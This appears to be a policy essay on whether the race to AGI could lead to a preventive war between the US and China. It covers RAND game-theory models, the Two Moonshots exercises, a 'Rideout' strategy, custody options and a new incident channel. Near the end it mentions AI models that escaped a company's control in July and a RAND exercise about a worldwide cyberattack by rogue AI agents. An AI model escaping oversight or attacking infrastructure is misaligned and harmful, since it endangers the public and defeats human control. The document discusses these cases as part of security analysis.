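In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could never test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect them from networks or find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a state with a far stronger economy and army could not safely invade a nuclear power.

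Fearon's argument removes much of the reason for a preventive attack only if governments believe it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. A government might still attack if it wrongly believed that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Most leaders probably don't believe this yet. Rendall and colleagues expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. They also see no sign so far that China is determined to race to build it. Delaney notes that doubt about whether language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. These doubts reduce the risk of an attack for now, but a dramatic breakthrough could quickly remove them.

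A rival may also doubt that the United States would misuse its power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, separate three things a rival might be unsure of: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would then use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of each at 50%, assuming the ones before it. These percentages are invented:

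- 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.
- If American reassurance cuts the last figure to 20%, the total falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%.

Even imperfect reassurance could therefore help. However, Patell and Guest explain that such promises are hard to believe because a country strong enough to dominate all others would have little to fear from breaking its word, and a future president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. They discuss stronger measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, but some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist.

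### Other paths to war

AI could cause a war even if no state attacks an AI project. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. One side's computers might already be compromised without its knowledge. AI could also give leaders less time to decide, especially if governments use it in decisions about nuclear weapons. Taiwan's chip factories would give states more to gain or lose in any crisis over the island.

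Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more or less likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a race discourages. The current race is fast but not very open, since American companies reportedly keep their strongest models to themselves.

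### When the odds of an attack are highest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more general way to judge the danger. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a later version of their study, which RAND published:

1. The expected shift in the balance of power, including how large, fast and lasting it would be.
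2. How well force or other preventive measures would work.
3. What those measures would cost, including the risk of a wider war.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because it will attack or because it will make extreme demands once it is stronger.

War is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. It is more likely still if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If armies and businesses adopt AI slowly, a country that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

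Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the absolute probability of war to be low. They found an attack more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as a way to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. One likely reason is that a country that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might expect to win easily, whereas a country that was behind would have to attack a strong opponent on the basis of a forecast.

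This judgement makes the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear somewhat less likely. They cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly fought the leader, but players in such a game have already accepted that AI could be decisive, and real leaders may not have. The judgement is also a reason to consider an attack by the winner. If the United States built AGI first, its most dangerous decision might be whether to bomb a Chinese project that was about to catch up.

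Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in persuading leaders that AGI is powerful, because it could make them more willing to attack. But a RAND game shows why it also matters whether they think AGI is dangerous to its owner.

### RAND's game of acceleration and restraint

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the race to a single choice. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate and pay less attention to risk. One of them will get there first. The game has four quantities:

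- *A* is what a country gains by being first.
- *B* is what it gains by being second.
- *x* is the chance that a cautious country comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the cost to each country if either one accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

If both countries are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − *x* but also brings on the cost. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays if:

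(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

When this is true, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were cautious. When *c* is larger, each country prefers to be cautious as long as its rival is.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.2. The left side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows what happens when the cost is below and above that figure. All the values are invented.

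| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 44 for that country, −4 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

With a cost of 10, a country can raise its result from 60 to 74 by accelerating against a cautious rival, so both accelerate and each ends up with 50. With a cost of 40, accelerating against a cautious rival would lower its result from 60 to 44, so mutual caution is stable. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, because it would get 20 that way and −4 by staying cautious.

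In the example, accelerating improves a country's chances by an amount worth 24 points, whatever its rival does. It adds the 40-point loss only if the rival would have been cautious, because otherwise both countries suffer that loss anyway. Caution is therefore the better choice only if the country believes its rival is more than 60% likely (24 ÷ 40) to be cautious too.

Katzke and Futerman believe superintelligence is so dangerous that mutual restraint would be stable even if inspections were far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, which is much lower than the 60% above. Both figures depend on invented payoffs, so they can't be used to work out how good real inspections would have to be.

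Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Each country can then promise to stay cautious until the other cheats. The promise can hold even with the lower cost, provided that AGI probably won't arrive in the next round and that both countries do better in the meantime if both are cautious than if both accelerate. As AGI gets closer, the threat of future punishment becomes a weaker deterrent. States that want such a bargain would therefore do well to make it early, and would need a way to detect cheating.

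In this simplified game, both countries have the same information and payoffs, and neither can choose to attack. War is included only as part of the cost they share. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper by Root (2026), includes sabotage. If the two sides play only once, they end up sabotaging each other, but shared risks can make cooperation possible.

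### The Two Moonshots exercises

RAND has also asked people to act out such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary American president. Someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion, and the participants considered options from their staffs before recommending a response.

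Each run had two turns. In the first, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said its system had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked for direct government support.

Participants spent much of the discussion on whether to believe these claims. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its normal procedures.

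Participants also disagreed about which danger was greater. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. This is close to what the RAND game would predict, since the first group saw a large benefit in winning and the second saw a large shared harm.

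Exercises like these can show what officials would want to know and where they would disagree, but not how likely war is. RAND chose the scenario, the participants faced no real consequences, and they were deciding only what the United States should do. A Chinese group given the second turn, in which an American company claims to have AGI, might have reacted quite differently.

### The Rideout strategy

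In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. It would not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The idea draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

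A sturdier industry would lower an attack's chance of success, the second of Burdette and Demelash's variables. They too recommend spreading AI development over well-protected data centres with spare capacity. But this would not reduce a rival's fear of what the data centres were producing.

Defences against AI-enabled forces could do more, because they would make coming second less disastrous. In the RAND example, the gap between first and second place is 80 points. If good defences on both sides reduced it to 30, the gain from accelerating would be 0.3 × 30 = 9, slightly less than the cost of 10, and mutual caution would be stable even if neither side became more afraid of AI.

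Nobody knows whether such defences would work against weapons that don't yet exist. A rival might also suspect that the defences were meant to protect the United States while it attacked. The strategy doesn't change the pace of AI development, so it offers little to people who mainly fear that developers will lose control of their systems.

### What this implies for custody

None of these studies compares custody arrangements, so the judgements in the table are inferences. These inferences assume that China is the rival and that its leaders take superintelligence seriously.

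| Arrangement | What would China fear? | What could it find out? | Could it stop the work by force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single American project | A permanent American lead | Where the main sites are, but less about the work | For a while, if there are only a few sites |
| A coalition without China | The same lead, with more countries behind it | Probably more, since secrets could leak from nine governments | With more difficulty, because it would have to hit several countries |
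| A joint facility that includes China | Secret control by another member | A good deal, if Chinese citizens work there | Fairly easily, but it would be attacking every other member |
| National projects under inspection | A hidden project or a sudden breakthrough | More than under the other arrangements, if inspectors have good access | About as easily as now, with better knowledge of the targets |

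A secret American project would probably be the most dangerous, because it would alarm China while giving it little reliable information. Leaving the work to private companies might reassure China less than Americans expect. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

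A coalition would be harder to attack successfully, but China would have just as much to fear. If the coalition built AGI first, it might also be tempted to use force to keep its monopoly. The allies would probably try to restrain the United States, but under Forethought's plan they could vote only on the project's decisions, not on what the American armed forces do.

A joint facility would end the race among its members, but someone would have to enforce the ban on everyone else. If China or the United States stayed outside, enforcing the ban could mean attacking a nuclear power to preserve a monopoly, the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more likely. The facility would therefore help keep the peace mainly if both countries joined.

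Inspected national projects look the least likely to lead to war, provided that neither country is far ahead. Inspections would prevent some wars that false alarms would otherwise cause. They could also confirm that an alarm was justified, but China would probably learn of the danger earlier than it would from spies, when a protest or a demand for talks could still work.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

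The United States and China have begun to exchange some information. Their presidents met in Washington in September 2026. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

The White House then published a fact sheet listing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence" because President Trump prefers the term, so the name is not evidence that they share a view of how powerful AI will become.

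Some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. According to Berkowitz, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting it up when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Trump has said that beating China matters most in the AI race, so the channel looks more like a precaution between rivals than a step towards slowing down.

The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If the OpenAI models that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the United States had attacked them. A quick call from Washington might have helped them decide, if they believed it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency" describes an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which a key need was to find out who was responsible.

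But the September announcement left it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. A company may take days to notice an escape, as OpenAI did in July, and its government can't warn anyone until it learns of the escape. The channel would do even less to reduce the fear that motivates a preventive attack, because a government close to a decisive lead would have a strong reason to deny that it was close.
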